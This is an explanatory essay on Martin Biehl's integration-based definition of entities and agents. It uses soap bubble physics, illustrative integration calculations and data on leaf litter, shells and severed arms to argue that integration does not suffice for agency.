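# Why an integrated thing need not be an agent: soap bubbles and partial organisms

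## What is the claim, and where does it come from?

In philosophy and the sciences of life and mind, an agent is a thing that acts. People and dogs are agents, as are bacteria according to many researchers, but pebbles are not. This distinction rests on another that gets less attention, between parts of the world that make up a single thing and parts that don't. The two halves of a soap bubble make up one bubble, but half a bubble and a rock on the ground below it don't make up anything. An arm and the body it grows from also make up one thing, and one sign of this is that arms are almost always found attached to bodies.

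In his doctoral thesis at the University of Hertfordshire, *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017), Martin Biehl turned such observations into a measure. He proposed that a thing is a pattern in space and time in which every part makes every other part more probable. In support, he pointed out that partial organisms (pieces of living things separated from the rest) are much rarer than whole ones. But he conceded that soap bubbles, which are not agents, have the same property. So the measure might identify the things in a world, but it cannot by itself identify which of them are agents.

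### Agents in a world of fixed laws

Biehl came to the concept of a thing through a puzzle about agents. To act is to make something happen, rather than have it happen to you. But if the laws of physics, random or not, determine everything that happens, there seems to be nothing left for an agent to make happen, so either the laws leave something open or agents do not exist.

Biehl grants that the laws of physics determine everything that happens and are the same everywhere, whether or not a human is present. But he thinks there is an obvious difference between a region of space with a human in it and a region without one, and gives the example that regions without humans are usually far less dangerous. He asks what this difference consists in, given that the physics is identical. He does not try to show that agents escape the laws, and he does not add a new kind of cause. Others do add one,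 such as Barandiaran (2025), who argues in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* that self-sustaining systems far from equilibrium ground a form of causality peculiar to agents, with actions in place of events and norms in place of laws.

Biehl works in toy universes whose laws he can write down completely, because an account of agents can easily sound compatible with physical law without being so. He leaves out most of real physics, including energy, reasoning that if agents turn out to need such a concept, that would be worth learning.

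### Patterns, trajectories and a glider

The best-known of these toy universes is John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of black and white cells that changes in steps. Its only laws are that a black cell stays black if two or three of its eight neighbours are black, a white cell turns black if exactly three are, and every other cell is white at the next step.

A *variable* here is one cell at one time step, so the same cell at steps 1 and 2 gives two variables. The whole system is a *multivariate Markov chain*. It is a Markov chain because the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state, and it is multivariate because each state consists of many variables. In the Game of Life those probabilities are all 0 or 1. Only the starting grid can be random, so assigning a probability to each possible starting grid determines the probability of everything later. A *trajectory* is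 one complete history, with a value for every cell at every step.

A glider is an arrangement of five black cells that reappears every four steps, shifted diagonally by one cell. Gliders are not part of the rules, yet anyone who watches the grid will say that one is moving across it. Biehl describes the glider as a *pattern*, a set of variables, at one or several times, each with a definite value. The pattern specifies the five black cells and a surrounding layer of white cells at each step of the glider's existence, and leaves the rest of the grid unspecified. The white layer comes from Beer (2014). *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life* works out which disturbances destroy a glider and how it changes under the others. Biehl's thesis is in large part an attempt to generalise that work.

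Even a small system contains a huge number of patterns, though. A grid of 4 by 4 cells watched for three steps has 48 variables. In a pattern, each variable is black, white or left open, so there are 3^48 patterns, roughly 8 × 10^22. On a bigger grid, the patterns include half a glider together with half of some motionless block far away, which we wouldn't normally call a thing. An *entity* is a part of the world, extended in space and time, that counts as one thing, and in a Markov chain Biehl takes the entities to be some selection from all the patterns. Selecting all of them would fit the position philosophers call unrestricted mereological composition, under which the half-glider with the half-block is as good an object as any. Biehl's intuition is that some patterns are more entity-like than others, and he calls the task of choosing among them the problem of identity.

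He proposes integration as a solution. Roughly, a pattern is integrated if, however one divides it, the whole is more probable than it would be if the parts were independent. He calls such patterns ι-entities, after the Greek letter iota.

### Why the test is for things and not for agents

Biehl did not set out to invent a new concept of agency. He took over an existing one from Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), who in *Defining Agency* had gone through a pile of definitions from robotics, artificial intelligence and theoretical biology. Some of these ask only for sensing and acting, others for goals, or for acting on one's own behalf. Barandiaran and colleagues complained that most of them lean on words like "action" and "goal" that are no clearer than "agent". As common ground they extracted the idea of a system "doing something by itself according to certain goals or norms" in a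 particular environment. (They then went on to much stronger conditions of their own, to do with how an agent produces and maintains itself.)

Definition 64 of Biehl's thesis slightly reworks the common ground. It defines an agent as an entity that exists within a strictly larger system and differs from other entities by showing perception, action and goal-directedness. "Strictly larger" means that the system must always contain something besides the agent. Biehl adds perception because it appears so often as a requirement in the literature. He admits that the definition is weak because it accepts any goal, even one unrelated to the agent's own survival. He counts all living organisms as agents, but notes that some authors exclude bacteria because they doubt that bacteria can represent anything. He thinks his arguments still hold if readers who agree with those authors replace "living organisms"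 with "humans".

He formalises three of the notions in that definition, entity, action and perception, but leaves goal-directedness undefined. The follow-up, *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns* (Biehl and Polani, 2017), also leaves it undefined. This body of work therefore contains no complete definition of an agent, and it would be unfair to read its account of entities as one.

The definition implies that agents are a subset of entities, so every agent must pass whatever test we adopt for being an entity. Biehl bases what he calls the non-preclusion argument on this. If we know that a green agent exists, then a definition on which all entities are blue must be wrong, because it excludes that agent. But the existence of a green agent does not justify requiring all entities to be green. If we required every feature that some agent has, we might end up with no entities at all.

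He uses the argument to rule out a popular way of representing agents, as a fixed set of variables. Real organisms, and gliders too, have three features that an account of entities must allow for:

- They have parts, in space and in time. One black cell is not a glider.
- They can change what they are made of. After enough steps a glider occupies none of its original cells. The same goes for a bacterium: if you keep track of the particles in it now, you will later find yourself watching particles adrift in the surroundings, because its metabolism has swapped them for others.
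- They could have been otherwise. A glider may occur in one trajectory and be absent from another, or be somewhere else. For living things Biehl can only argue from plausibility, since no one has access to other histories of the universe. He imagines two identical aquariums with a different fish in each, and sees nothing in the laws of physics to stop either fish from being where the other one is.

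The third is the main problem for sets of cells, because a set is the same in every trajectory and only the colours vary. A pattern includes the colours, so it can occur in one trajectory and not in another. Organisms are also born, die, grow and replicate, and Biehl leaves open whether his account can accommodate these features.

The non-preclusion argument can only show that a definition of entities is too narrow. It gives no reason to reject the view that every pattern is an entity, since that view precludes nothing. Requiring integration restricts which patterns count as entities, so the argument does not support that requirement, though Biehl does not put it this way. The case for integration has to come from examples like the arm and the bubble.

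It also determines what would count as a counterexample. A condition is *necessary* for being an agent if every agent meets it, and *sufficient* if everything that meets it is an agent. Biehl proposes that integration is both necessary and sufficient for being an entity, but only necessary for being an agent. An integrated soap bubble is consistent with this proposal. It refutes only the stronger claim that integration suffices for agency, which he never made. A counterexample would be an agent that is not integrated, such as an organism that can be divided into parts that do not make each other more probable. By his own argument, Biehl would then have to give up the definition. An integrated pattern that no one could regard as a single thing would also be awkward for him, and he reports a few counterintuitive ι-entities in the tiny example systems at the end of the thesis.

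### From half a bacterium to half a bubble

The idea is a little older than the thesis, and it did not originally involve a soap bubble. In *Towards information based spatiotemporal patterns as a foundation for agent representation*, an artificial life conference paper, Biehl, Ikegami and Polani (2016) compared a bacterium with a rock. They reasoned that both hold together over time, since where there is a rock now, there will very probably be one a moment later. But the two differ in space. Half a bacterium is much less likely than a whole one, whereas half a rock is still a rock, and small rocks are common. Biehl and colleagues therefore expected living things to be more strongly integrated in space than rocks or crystals.

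Biehl and colleagues did not claim that a high enough degree of integration indicates life, though readers could easily take the comparison that way. Even then, they planned to find patterns suitable for persistent objects of every kind, including rocks and crystals, and only afterwards to pick out those that perceive, act and have goals. But they had no example of a lifeless object whose halves are as rare as half a bacterium. They also ran the Game of Life on the 4 by 4 grid and calculated a crude stand-in for integration, which considers only the cut into single cells. A blank stretch of history scored 4.9, and the two highest-scoring stretches scored 81.9 and 85.4. That ordering is sensible, but we learn little about agents from it, and they called the results inconclusive on that point.

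The missing example, a soap bubble, came from Eric Smith, and Biehl thanks him for it in a footnote to the first chapter of the thesis. A whole bubble can last for minutes, but half of one lasts only a split second. Soap bubbles are plainly lifeless, yet their parts are, if anything, even rarer on their own than parts of organisms.

In that first chapter, Biehl uses the rarity of partial organisms to make the measure plausible and the soap bubble to show its limits. He returns to both examples in section 5.3.5, on the problem of identity, where he asks what makes something one thing. Here bubbles are his best non-living example in favour of integration, followed by hurricanes and tornadoes. For contrast, he considers a monkey's leg and a piece of tree trunk. He allows that the leg may slightly raise the probability of the trunk, but it raises the probability of the rest of the monkey far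 more. The bubble can serve both purposes because it supports integration as a test of whether something is one thing, but is a counterexample to integration as a test of agency.

Partial organisms could also serve as counterexamples. A severed arm looks like a single object, with a hand and a forearm that make each other more probable, and it is hardly an agent. If that is right, the arm, like the bubble, is an integrated thing that does not act. Biehl does not argue this in the thesis, so it needs its own defence. The lone arm matters to him only because its rarity is evidence about the whole body, and he never asks whether the arm itself passes the test.

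*Specific and Complete Local Integration of Patterns in Bayesian Networks* (Biehl, Ikegami and Polani, 2017), a journal article published in May, a month after the thesis, puts the bubble first. It opens by contrasting the two halves of a bubble with half a bubble and a rock. It then extends the comparison to time: a bubble now and the "same" bubble later are more like parts of one thing than the bubble now and the rock later. Further on, the arm and the rock replace the monkey's leg and the tree trunk. Biehl and colleagues are also franker here about how much such examples can prove, calling the motivation "purely heuristic". They would much prefer a formal problem to which ι-entities are the best solution, but knew of none. Without one, they write, these entities risk being "artefacts of an ill-conceived conceptual approach". They see the article's main result, a theorem about how whole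 trajectories break up into ι-entities, as a possible first step towards finding such a problem.

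## Why does a soap bubble count as integrated?

A soap bubble is a film of soapy water closed around some air. The film is about a micrometre (a thousandth of a millimetre) thick. Even giant bubbles have films of roughly that thickness, according to the physicist Burton, quoted in Science News Explores' *Scientists find the secret to colossal bubbles*.

Enlarging a liquid surface takes energy, so the surface pulls inwards on whatever holds its edge. The force per metre of edge is called surface tension, γ. For soapy water it is about 0.025 newtons per metre, roughly a third of the value for plain water. A soap film has an inner and an outer surface, so it pulls with a force of 2γ per metre of edge.

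Without air trapped inside, the film would shrink into a droplet. In a bubble, it shrinks only until the air pushes back equally hard. It settles into a sphere because that shape has the least surface area for the volume it encloses.

An imaginary cut around the equator of a bubble of radius r shows how its two halves hold each other in place. The air inside is at a slightly higher pressure than the air outside, and it pushes the halves apart with a force of πr² times the excess pressure. The film pulls them together along the equator, which is 2πr long, with a force of 2γ × 2πr, where γ is the surface tension. The bubble is at rest, so the two forces are equal, and the excess pressure must be 4γ/r. *The Life of a Surface Bubble* (Miguet, Rouyer and Rio, 2021) gives the same formula.

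In a bubble 5 centimetres across, the pressure inside exceeds the pressure outside by 4 pascals, about 1/25,000 of atmospheric pressure. The two halves pull on each other with a force of about 0.008 newtons, a hundred times the weight of the film. If one half disappeared, nothing would balance the pull on the other half's edge.

### What happens after a puncture

Biehl says half bubbles last a split second while whole ones can last minutes, but he gives no measurements. We can check his claim against the physics of bursting films, which is well tested.

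When a hole opens, the film pulls its edge away from the hole with a force of 2γ per metre. The moving edge sweeps up the liquid in its path and collects it in a thick rim. If the edge moves at speed U through a film of thickness h and density ρ, each metre of rim picks up a mass of ρhU every second and has to bring it from rest to speed U. That takes a force of ρhU². Setting this equal to 2γ gives

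U = √(2γ/ρh).

This is the Taylor–Culick speed, which *Thin Film Rupture from the Atomic Scale* (2022) derives from the same balance. According to *Holes and cracks in rigid foam films* (2015), Taylor and Culick published their analyses in 1959 and 1960, and McEntee and Mysels tested the law extensively in 1969 on soap films thicker than 50 nanometres.

With a surface tension γ of 0.025 newtons per metre, a density of 1000 kilograms per cubic metre and a film 1 micrometre thick, the edge moves at about 7 metres per second. On a 5 cm bubble, it takes about 11 milliseconds to travel the 7.9 cm around the surface to the point opposite the puncture. Half a bubble with a free edge all around its equator would be gone in about 6 milliseconds, since the edge has only half as far to go. This time changes less than proportionally with the film's thickness. The half bubble would last about 18 milliseconds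 if the film were ten times thicker, and about 1 millisecond if it were 50 nanometres thick.

This is an estimate for a half bubble that nobody has prepared. The nearest experiment is probably in *The Life of a Free Soap Film* (2010), where the experimenters released flat soap films from a frame along all their edges at once, and the films retracted and broke up into droplets. *Bursting of rigid bubbles* (2013) reports good agreement with the formula for an ordinary detergent solution, but in films with rigid surfaces the hole opened more slowly than predicted and then almost stopped. So "split seconds" is right for the bubbles children blow but may not be for every soap film.

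Whole bubbles burst because the film thins as liquid drains to the bottom and evaporates. *An optimized recipe for making giant bubble* (2022) gives an evaporation rate of 10 to 50 nanometres per second. At that rate, a film one micrometre thick would evaporate completely in 20 to 100 seconds. If a typical lifetime is one minute, the whole bubble lasts about 10,000 times as long as the half, which supports Biehl's contrast.

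### From milliseconds to bits

Biehl never writes the bubble out as a pattern with probabilities, so the numbers here are only illustrative. Suppose a bubble fills a certain place in the air one thousandth of the time. We cut it into a left and a right half. To calculate the specific local integration (SLI), we divide the probability of the whole pattern by the product of the probabilities of its parts, then take the logarithm.

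The left half occurs whenever the whole bubble does, plus whenever the left half is there alone. If halves are never there alone, each half has the same probability as the whole, 0.001. The SLI is then the base-2 logarithm of 0.001/(0.001 × 0.001), or about 10 bits. Other assumptions give other values:

| How often the whole bubble is there | How often each half is there alone | SLI |
|---|---|---|
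| 1 in 1,000,000 | never | 19.9 bits |
| 1 in 1,000 | never | 10.0 bits |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000,000 | 10.0 bits |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 8.0 bits |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 31 in 1,000 | 0 bits |
| 1 in 2 | never | 1 bit |
| always | never | 0 bits |

The third row uses the ratio of lifetimes from above, so each half occurs alone one ten-thousandth as often as the whole. This makes no visible difference to the SLI, which would still be 8 bits even if each half occurred alone as often as the complete bubble. The halves would count as independent only if each occurred alone about 31 times as often as the whole. Biehl's evidence for the example is that half bubbles are short-lived, but they could last much longer and the bubble would still count as integrated.

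The rarity of the bubble itself has a far bigger effect. A bubble that is there half the time gets 1 bit and one that is there a thousandth of the time gets 10, even though the same surface tension holds both together and in both cases the halves never occur apart. A bubble that was always there would get 0, because its left half would already be certain and its right half could not make it any more probable.

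This follows from a theorem in the 2017 article. For a pattern of probability q cut into n parts, Biehl and colleagues prove that the SLI can be at most −(n − 1) log q, and that it reaches this ceiling only if no part ever occurs without the whole. A bubble whose halves never occur alone is at its ceiling, so its SLI depends only on how rare the bubble is, and rises as the bubble gets rarer. The raw SLI therefore combines how firmly a thing holds together with how rarely it occurs. Dividing the SLI by the ceiling would measure cohesion alone. Both the 10-bit bubble and the 1-bit bubble would then score 100%, and the bubble with equally common halves would score 80%.

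To count as a thing on Biehl's definition, the bubble must also have a positive SLI for every other way of cutting it up, so the lowest value must be positive. Cutting off a small patch of film can give a lower value than cutting the bubble in half, because the patch might also appear in bubbles of different sizes that drift through the same place. If the patch is there ten times as often as our bubble, cutting it off gives only 6.6 bits. If the pattern also includes the air inside, the lowest value is almost zero, since there is air at that spot nearly all the time anyway. The bubble still passes, because the value should be slightly positive: a bubble around the spot rules out the few other things that could be there, such as a finger.

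"A bubble is there" also covers an enormous number of exact arrangements of film. Biehl's patterns specify an exact value for each variable, so a bubble described that precisely would be much rarer than one in a thousand, and its halves would score correspondingly higher.

### The same bubble a moment later

Biehl uses the same measure for space and time, so the stages of a bubble's life also have to make each other more probable. Suppose a bubble lasts a minute on average and drifts, so that a second from now it is about equally likely to be in any of five places. If we know the bubble is here now, each of those places has about a 20% chance of containing a bubble a second later. Without knowing that, we would put the chance at one in a thousand. The probability is 200 times higher, so the SLI for the cut between the two moments is about 7.6 bits.

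If one event raises the probability of another, the second also raises the probability of the first. So a bubble here now makes it more probable that there was one nearby a second ago, as we would expect of something that lasts for a while after someone blows it.

The result depends heavily on how far apart the moments are. An ordinary bubble will have burst after an hour, so its earlier presence is little help in predicting whether there is a bubble in the area, unless someone is still blowing them. A half bubble fails the test even when the moments are only a tenth of a second apart.

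A pattern that specifies only two moments, though, also fits a history in which the first bubble bursts and another drifts into its place. To exclude this, the pattern has to include the moments in between. Biehl's patterns can include them, and the bubble can remain the same bubble while its film drains and evaporates.

### Hemispheres, foams and very old bubbles

A large bubble at the surface of a bath forms a dome, and some of these half bubbles last for minutes. Miguet and colleagues, who consider surface bubbles with lifetimes of about 1 to 1000 seconds, explain the shape using the Bond number, which compares gravity with surface tension. It equals ρgR²/γ, where ρ is the liquid's density, g is the acceleration due to gravity, R is the dome's radius of curvature and γ is the surface tension. If the number is far below 1, the bubble stays spherical and mostly under the surface. If it is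 far above 1, the exposed film is close to a perfect hemisphere with a flat base of liquid beneath it. For a soap bubble 5 cm across, the number is around 250.

So half a sphere of soap film can last. A dome of film resting on liquid has no free edge, because the film joins the liquid all the way round, and the liquid closes off the air below. A wire frame can also hold a film's edge. Biehl's remark is correct if limited to films with a free edge.

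A dome is an upper half without a lower half, so domes reduce the SLI. If upper halves were in our place 31 thousandths of the time in total, and lower halves still never occurred alone, the cut would give about 5 bits instead of 10. This value would stay positive as long as the upper half was not always there.

Groups of bubbles cause a different problem. Neighbouring bubbles in a foam share walls, so each bubble makes its neighbours more probable. By Biehl's test, a pair of neighbours can then be a thing too, and so can a larger clump. This may be acceptable, since Biehl and colleagues point out that real things often come in hierarchies, as animals consist of cells. But bubbles that do not touch also tend to come in groups, because people blow many at a time. If a bubble here raises the chance of one half a metre away from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, the cut between the two gives 3.3 bits.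 That is less than the 10 bits for the two halves of one bubble, but the definition only requires more than zero. If every other cut also gives more than zero, the two bubbles count as one thing, which hardly anyone would accept. Biehl's examples show that the halves of a bubble belong together more strongly than a bubble and a rock do, but not that zero is the right threshold.

Then there are bubbles that last far longer than minutes. Roux, Duchesne and Baudoin (2022), in *Everlasting bubbles and liquid films resisting drainage, evaporation, and nuclei-induced bursting*, made small bubbles from water, glycerol and plastic particles instead of soap. The particles stopped the liquid from draining, and the glycerol absorbed moisture from the air to make up for evaporation. One bubble lasted 465 days in ordinary air, which Guinness World Records' *Longest lasting bubble* lists as the record.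 (It had turned slightly green in its last month, and Roux and colleagues suspect that something living in it caused the rupture.)

Soap bubbles have lasted nearly as long, and perhaps longer, in protected conditions. The Christian Science Monitor's *All About Bubbles* reports that Eiffel Plasterer kept a four-inch bubble in a jar for 340 days using soap solution with glycerin. Roux and colleagues cite a 1969 paper by A. V. Grosse, *Soap bubbles: Two years old and six centimeters in diameter*, on bubbles in a controlled atmosphere.

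A long-lived soap bubble still depends on having a closed film, so these records do not undermine the example. But they show that the measure depends on rarity in an odd way. Suppose we take the probabilities from one year in Plasterer's jar. The bubble was there for 340 of 365 days, or 93% of the time, so cutting it in half gives about 0.1 bits. A bubble that passes through someone's garden for a minute gets 10 bits or more. If we took the probabilities from all the jars in Indiana instead, Plasterer's bubble would also score very highly.

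To give a real bubble an integration score, someone has to decide which situations to count, and the score depends on that decision at least as much as on the bubble's surface tension. This choice does not arise in Biehl's toy universes, because the laws and the probabilities of the starting states are given.

### What the bubble refutes

Almost nobody would call a soap bubble an agent. A breeze moves it, evaporation thins it and a speck of dust bursts it, and we can explain all of this without mentioning anything the bubble does. Surface tension and air pressure also explain why it returns to a sphere after a gust squashes it, though this might look like pursuing a goal. Biehl introduces the bubble in his first chapter and treats it as obvious that it isn't an agent, without saying whether it lacks action, perception or goals.

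If that is right, a single integrated bubble is enough to prove that integration does not suffice for agency. Biehl's other non-living cases, hurricanes, tornadoes and "maybe human created artefacts", add no logical force, though they do make it harder to dismiss soap films as a curiosity. (Hurricanes are a less clean case than bubbles because they keep themselves going, and some accounts of agency care about that.)

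Requiring a higher SLI for agents would not reliably separate them from bubbles, because SLI grows with rarity. Biehl and colleagues originally expected living things to be more integrated in space than rocks, which might suggest such a threshold. But if it were 15 bits, a bubble that is there one thousandth of the time would fall short, while an equally cohesive bubble that is there one millionth of the time would pass with 19.9 bits. A common bacterium could fall below the threshold just because it was common. A threshold on cohesion alone would not help either, since a bubble whose halves never occur apart already has the highest possible score.

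None of this counts against the claim that every agent is integrated. To test that claim we have to look at organisms.

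## Are partial organisms really rarer than whole ones?

Biehl's example of a partial organism is an arm, which we see attached to a human body far more often than on its own. He concludes that the arm and the rest of the body seem to make each other more probable, and he thinks the same holds for the parts of all living organisms.

This argument slides from one comparison to another. Lone arms are rare compared with attached arms. But integration requires the rest of the body to be more probable when the arm is there than it is in general. Biehl makes the right comparison himself when he gets to the monkey's leg and the tree trunk, because he asks whether the leg makes a piece of trunk more common than such pieces are anyway. His formula makes it too. If we cut a pattern into parts A and B, the formula requires

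P(B given A) / P(B) > 1,

and the SLI is the logarithm of that ratio. If 999 arms in 1,000 have a body attached, the top of the fraction is 0.999. The bottom is the base rate, the probability that a body is there whether or not an arm is, and counting lone arms does not give us that.

So even if fragments of organisms are as rare as Biehl thinks, a conclusion about integration requires a further step. It is also not obvious that the fragments are that rare.

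### Leaves, wood and shells

Biehl's claim fits arms well, because people seldom lose one and a lost arm soon rots. But trees drop leaves, mammals shed hair and skin, and clams leave their shells behind when they die, so the claim fits these parts less well.

Biehl writes "partial living organisms" at one point, which might restrict the claim to pieces that are still alive, such as plant cuttings. But a severed arm does not stay alive for long, and the probabilities depend only on whether the part is there without the rest. On that reading, dead leaves and empty shells also count.

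The number of loose parts depends on how fast they come off and how long they last. Soil scientists use this relationship to work out how long fallen leaves survive. *Role of Litter Turnover in Soil Quality in Tropical Degraded Lands* describes a method that Jenny and colleagues proposed for tropical rainforests, where leaves fall and rot at a nearly constant rate. The average time a leaf spends on the ground is then the total litter, including the past year's fall, divided by the amount that falls in a year.

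The same reasoning works for leaves still on the tree. If every leaf eventually falls and the totals stay steady, the ratio of loose to attached leaves equals the time a leaf lasts on the ground divided by the time it spends on the tree. Hair works the same way. A person has roughly 100,000 hairs on their head and sheds 50 to 100 a day, so a hair stays on for about three to five years. Loose hairs will outnumber attached ones wherever they last longer than that, which they might in an undisturbed attic but not in a house that is vacuumed regularly.

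Leaves last much longer in some places than in others. For *Leaf litter decomposition rates increase with rising mean annual temperature*, researchers took leaves of one tree species from a single site and left them to rot in wet Hawaiian mountain forests that differed in temperature by about 5 °C. The leaves lasted about 600 days at the slowest site and 250 at the fastest, and this time fell by 31 days for each degree of warming.

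Larch litter lasts much longer. *Phosphorus dynamics in litter–soil systems during litter decomposition in larch plantations* reports that 34% to 42.5% of the litter remained after four years, and that it took 11 to 14 years to lose 95%. These decay rates imply an average lifetime of four to five years. Larches carry their needles for only about half the year, so if the litter is mostly needles, there should be eight to ten times as much needle material on the ground as on the branches.

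For wood, the comparison supports Biehl. *Operational assessment tool for forest carbon dynamics for the United States* uses a model to estimate that forests in the contiguous states held 16.2 billion tonnes of living carbon in 2001, with 2.7 billion in dead wood and 2.2 billion in litter. Living plants therefore held about six times as much carbon as dead wood. Foliage would have to make up 14% of the living carbon to equal the litter, and it is usually closer to 5%. So most of the wood in these forests is probably on living trees and most of the leaf material is probably on the ground, though litter also includes twigs.

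Not all dead wood is in fragments, either. *The largest European forest carbon stocks are in the Dinaric Alps* describes two old-growth forests where about a third of the dead wood was still standing.

The totals also vary with climate. According to *Integrated global assessment of the natural forest carbon potential*, dead wood and litter together hold 22% as much carbon as living trees in tropical forests, 33% in temperate forests and 80% in cold boreal forests. *Soil moisture controls the partitioning of carbon stocks* reports that in a managed boreal landscape, the organic layer of the soil held 59 tonnes of carbon per hectare and the trees 58. But much of that layer will have rotted too far for anyone to recognise a leaf in it, so the count also depends on when we think a fallen leaf stops being a leaf.

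The best figures I would trust for comparing kinds of part come from the seabed, where Tyler and Kowalewski (2023), in *The quality of the fossil record across higher taxa*, counted living animals and dead remains from the same sites off North Carolina:

| Group | Living | Dead |
|---|---|---|
| Bivalves (clams and their relatives) | 890 | 47,660 |
| Snails | 2,103 | 5,465 |
| Sea urchins and sand dollars | 877 | 249 |
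| Crabs, shrimps and their relatives | 2,944 | 57 |
| Starfish | 133 | 0 |

Tyler and Kowalewski found more than fifty dead bivalves for each living one, and more than fifty living crabs and shrimps for each dead one. They took the dead material from separate bulk samples, so the ratio for any one group is rough, but this can't explain such a large difference between groups. The difference arises because clam shells are much sturdier than crab shells, even though a crab sheds its shell many times as it grows and a clam leaves only one.

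The numbers also depend on how one counts. A bivalve's shell has two valves, so Tyler and Kowalewski divided the number of loose valves by two to estimate the number of animals. If none were still joined, their 47,660 dead bivalves were about 95,000 separate valves. The zero for starfish may be partly due to the sieve, which had holes almost 5 millimetres wide. A dead starfish falls apart into small plates, many of which would have slipped through.

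Shells can even outlast the population that made them. In *A decline in molluscan carbonate production*, Tomašových, Gallmetzer and colleagues (2018) dated shells from the floor of the Gulf of Trieste. Three shells of the small clam *Gouldia minima* from the same two-centimetre layer were roughly 700, 1,700 and 2,900 years old. The species has almost disappeared from the area over the past two centuries, but its shells are still abundant near the surface of the sediment.

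So Biehl's claim is true of arms but false of clam shells and, most likely, larch needles. The SLI has to be positive for every cut, including those that remove a single leaf or shell. A defender therefore can't restrict the claim to large pieces with a bit of everything in them, such as half a fish, even though these are rare in nature.

### Common fragments, integrated wholes

Integration does not require fragments to be rare, which helps Biehl's case. Suppose that a left valve lies at a certain spot on the seabed with probability 0.01, a right valve lies beside it with probability 0.01, and both are there with probability 0.001. Nine in ten left valves then have no partner, but the presence of a left valve still raises the chance of a right one from 1% to 10%. Both are there ten times as often as they would be if the valves were independent, so the SLI is the base-2 logarithm of 10, or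 about 3.3 bits.

Rare fragments do not guarantee integration either. Suppose two spots in the Pacific, a thousand kilometres apart, each contain water 99.9% of the time and a fish otherwise. If the two spots are independent, both contain water with probability 0.998001. The first contains water and the second a fish with probability 0.000999, so the "whole" is 999 times as common as this lone part. Yet the SLI is 0, because finding water at one spot does not change the 99.9% chance of finding it at the other.

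It can even be negative. If there were only one fish in the ocean, it could never be at both spots at once, so the probability of water at both would be 0.998. This is slightly lower than if the spots were independent, so each part makes the other less probable. But the whole is still 998 times as common as either part without the other.

The test is whether the share of arms with a body attached is higher than the base rate of bodies. Arms pass easily. If a body occupies the relevant place one time in a million, the test requires only that more than one arm in a million have a body attached. Biehl's conclusion about arms is right, but it would still be right if lone arms were far more common than they are.

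The North Carolina bivalves pass too. At face value, the counts imply that 1.8% of the shells had a living animal inside. Suppose one clam-sized spot in 10,000 on the seabed contains living clam flesh. Finding a shell there then makes the flesh 183 times as probable, and the cut between flesh and shell gives 7.5 bits. It would give 13.3 bits if no shells were empty, so the empty shells lower the score but leave it well above zero.

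A part can remain integrated with an organism after it has come off. If 5% of the spots in a park are within twenty metres of an oak, but 95% of the spots with an oak leaf on the ground are, then the cut between leaf and oak gives 4.2 bits. Parts that exist at different times can be integrated too. *Ghosts of Yellowstone* reports that the mix of animal bones on the ground in the park matches several decades of past wildlife surveys better than it matches the animals living there now. Finding an elk's bone may barely change the probability that an elk is nearby today, but it greatly raises the probability that one was there decades ago. Since Biehl's patterns extend through time, the living elk and its later bone can belong to one pattern. He does not discuss such cases, and it is unclear whether he would welcome them.

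### Whose probabilities?

Biehl's examples don't make clear where the probabilities come from. He talks about how rarely we *see* a lone arm, which suggests an observer's sample, but with the monkey's leg and the trunk he talks about what exists in the universe. In the formal definition, the probabilities come from a Markov chain, and in their 2016 paper Biehl and colleagues imagined a model of the entire biosphere.

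In a model universe, the probability that a part occurs at a given place and time is the total probability of all the histories in which it does. For the Earth, we have only one history, so when we count shells or leaves, we use many places in that history as a substitute for one place in many histories. This is reasonable if the places are alike, but many are not, such as seabed and desert.

The choice greatly affects the SLI for the monkey's leg. In a dense rainforest, almost every point is within ten metres of a tree trunk, so a monkey's leg does not make a nearby trunk more probable, and the SLI is about 0. But forests cover only about 8% of the Earth's surface. If 80% of monkeys' legs are near a trunk, a trunk is ten times as probable near a leg as near a random point on the surface, which gives 3.3 bits. For a random point in the observable universe, the chance of a trunk nearby is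 below 1 in 10^65, assuming there are no trees on other planets, so the SLI is over 200 bits.

Biehl's comparison still holds, because monkeys are rarer than trees, so the leg raises the probability of the rest of the monkey more than that of the trunk. But the threshold is zero, so whether the cut between leg and trunk counts against treating them as one thing depends on where we look.

Whether partial organisms seem rarer than whole ones can also depend on where the observer looks. Someone who knew chickens only from the supermarket would conclude that chicken legs normally come without the rest of the bird, while a farmer would conclude the opposite.

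Biehl interprets the SLI, among other ways, as the code length saved by describing parts together instead of separately. In an ideal code, an event of probability *p* gets a code word of length −log *p*. Two parts that each have probability 1/1,000 and never occur apart take about 10 bits each to describe separately but only about 10 bits in total to describe together, so the SLI is about 10 bits. These lengths depend on how often the code's users encounter each thing, so a code designed for butchers would have a short word for a leg, which a code designed for zookeepers might not need.

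Biehl also makes the "very speculative" suggestion that people may have divided their history into things in a related way, because they need to communicate about what did happen more often than about what could have happened. This might explain why we care about the things in one particular history. But we cannot use it to choose the probabilities, because code word lengths still depend on how probable the parts are across all histories.

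### Why arms stay on bodies

Lone arms are rare because arms seldom come off and because severed arms do not last. An arm's cells need oxygen and nutrients from the blood that the heart pumps. The body also repairs damaged tissue and fights off bacteria. Without a blood supply, muscle starts to die within hours, and then the arm decays.

An arm depends on the rest of the body more than the body depends on the arm, since people can live for decades without one. The SLI does not reflect this difference because it is the same in both directions.

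Half bubbles are rare for a different reason. Every bubble that bursts is briefly a partial bubble, so partial bubbles form about as often as whole ones, but the film's pull on its free edge destroys them almost at once. No such imbalance of forces destroys a severed arm, which can keep its shape for days. The arm eventually rots because nothing maintains it. A whole corpse rots too, so being whole is not enough to preserve a body.

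This also helps explain which parts of organisms are common on their own. Hair, shell and most of the wood in a large trunk contain no living cells even while attached. They need little or no upkeep from the body, so they can last for years or centuries without it.

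## Is a part of an organism an integrated thing too?

Arms are almost certainly ι-entities by Biehl's definition, though he never applies his test to the arm itself. An arm would fail the test only if some part of it were no more common next to the rest of the arm than elsewhere, and such a part is hard to think of.

An arm is a second counterexample to the idea that integration is enough for agency, since hardly anyone would call an arm an agent. It is harder to exclude than the bubble because an attached arm is living tissue, so requiring agents to be alive would not rule it out.

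The arm's score does not depend on whether it is attached. A pattern leaves everything outside it open, so the probability of an arm in a given place covers every history with an arm there, with or without a body. As Biehl and colleagues point out, a pattern that is an entity in one history is an entity in every history in which it occurs. (An arm changes after it comes off, so this requires a description loose enough to fit it before and after.)

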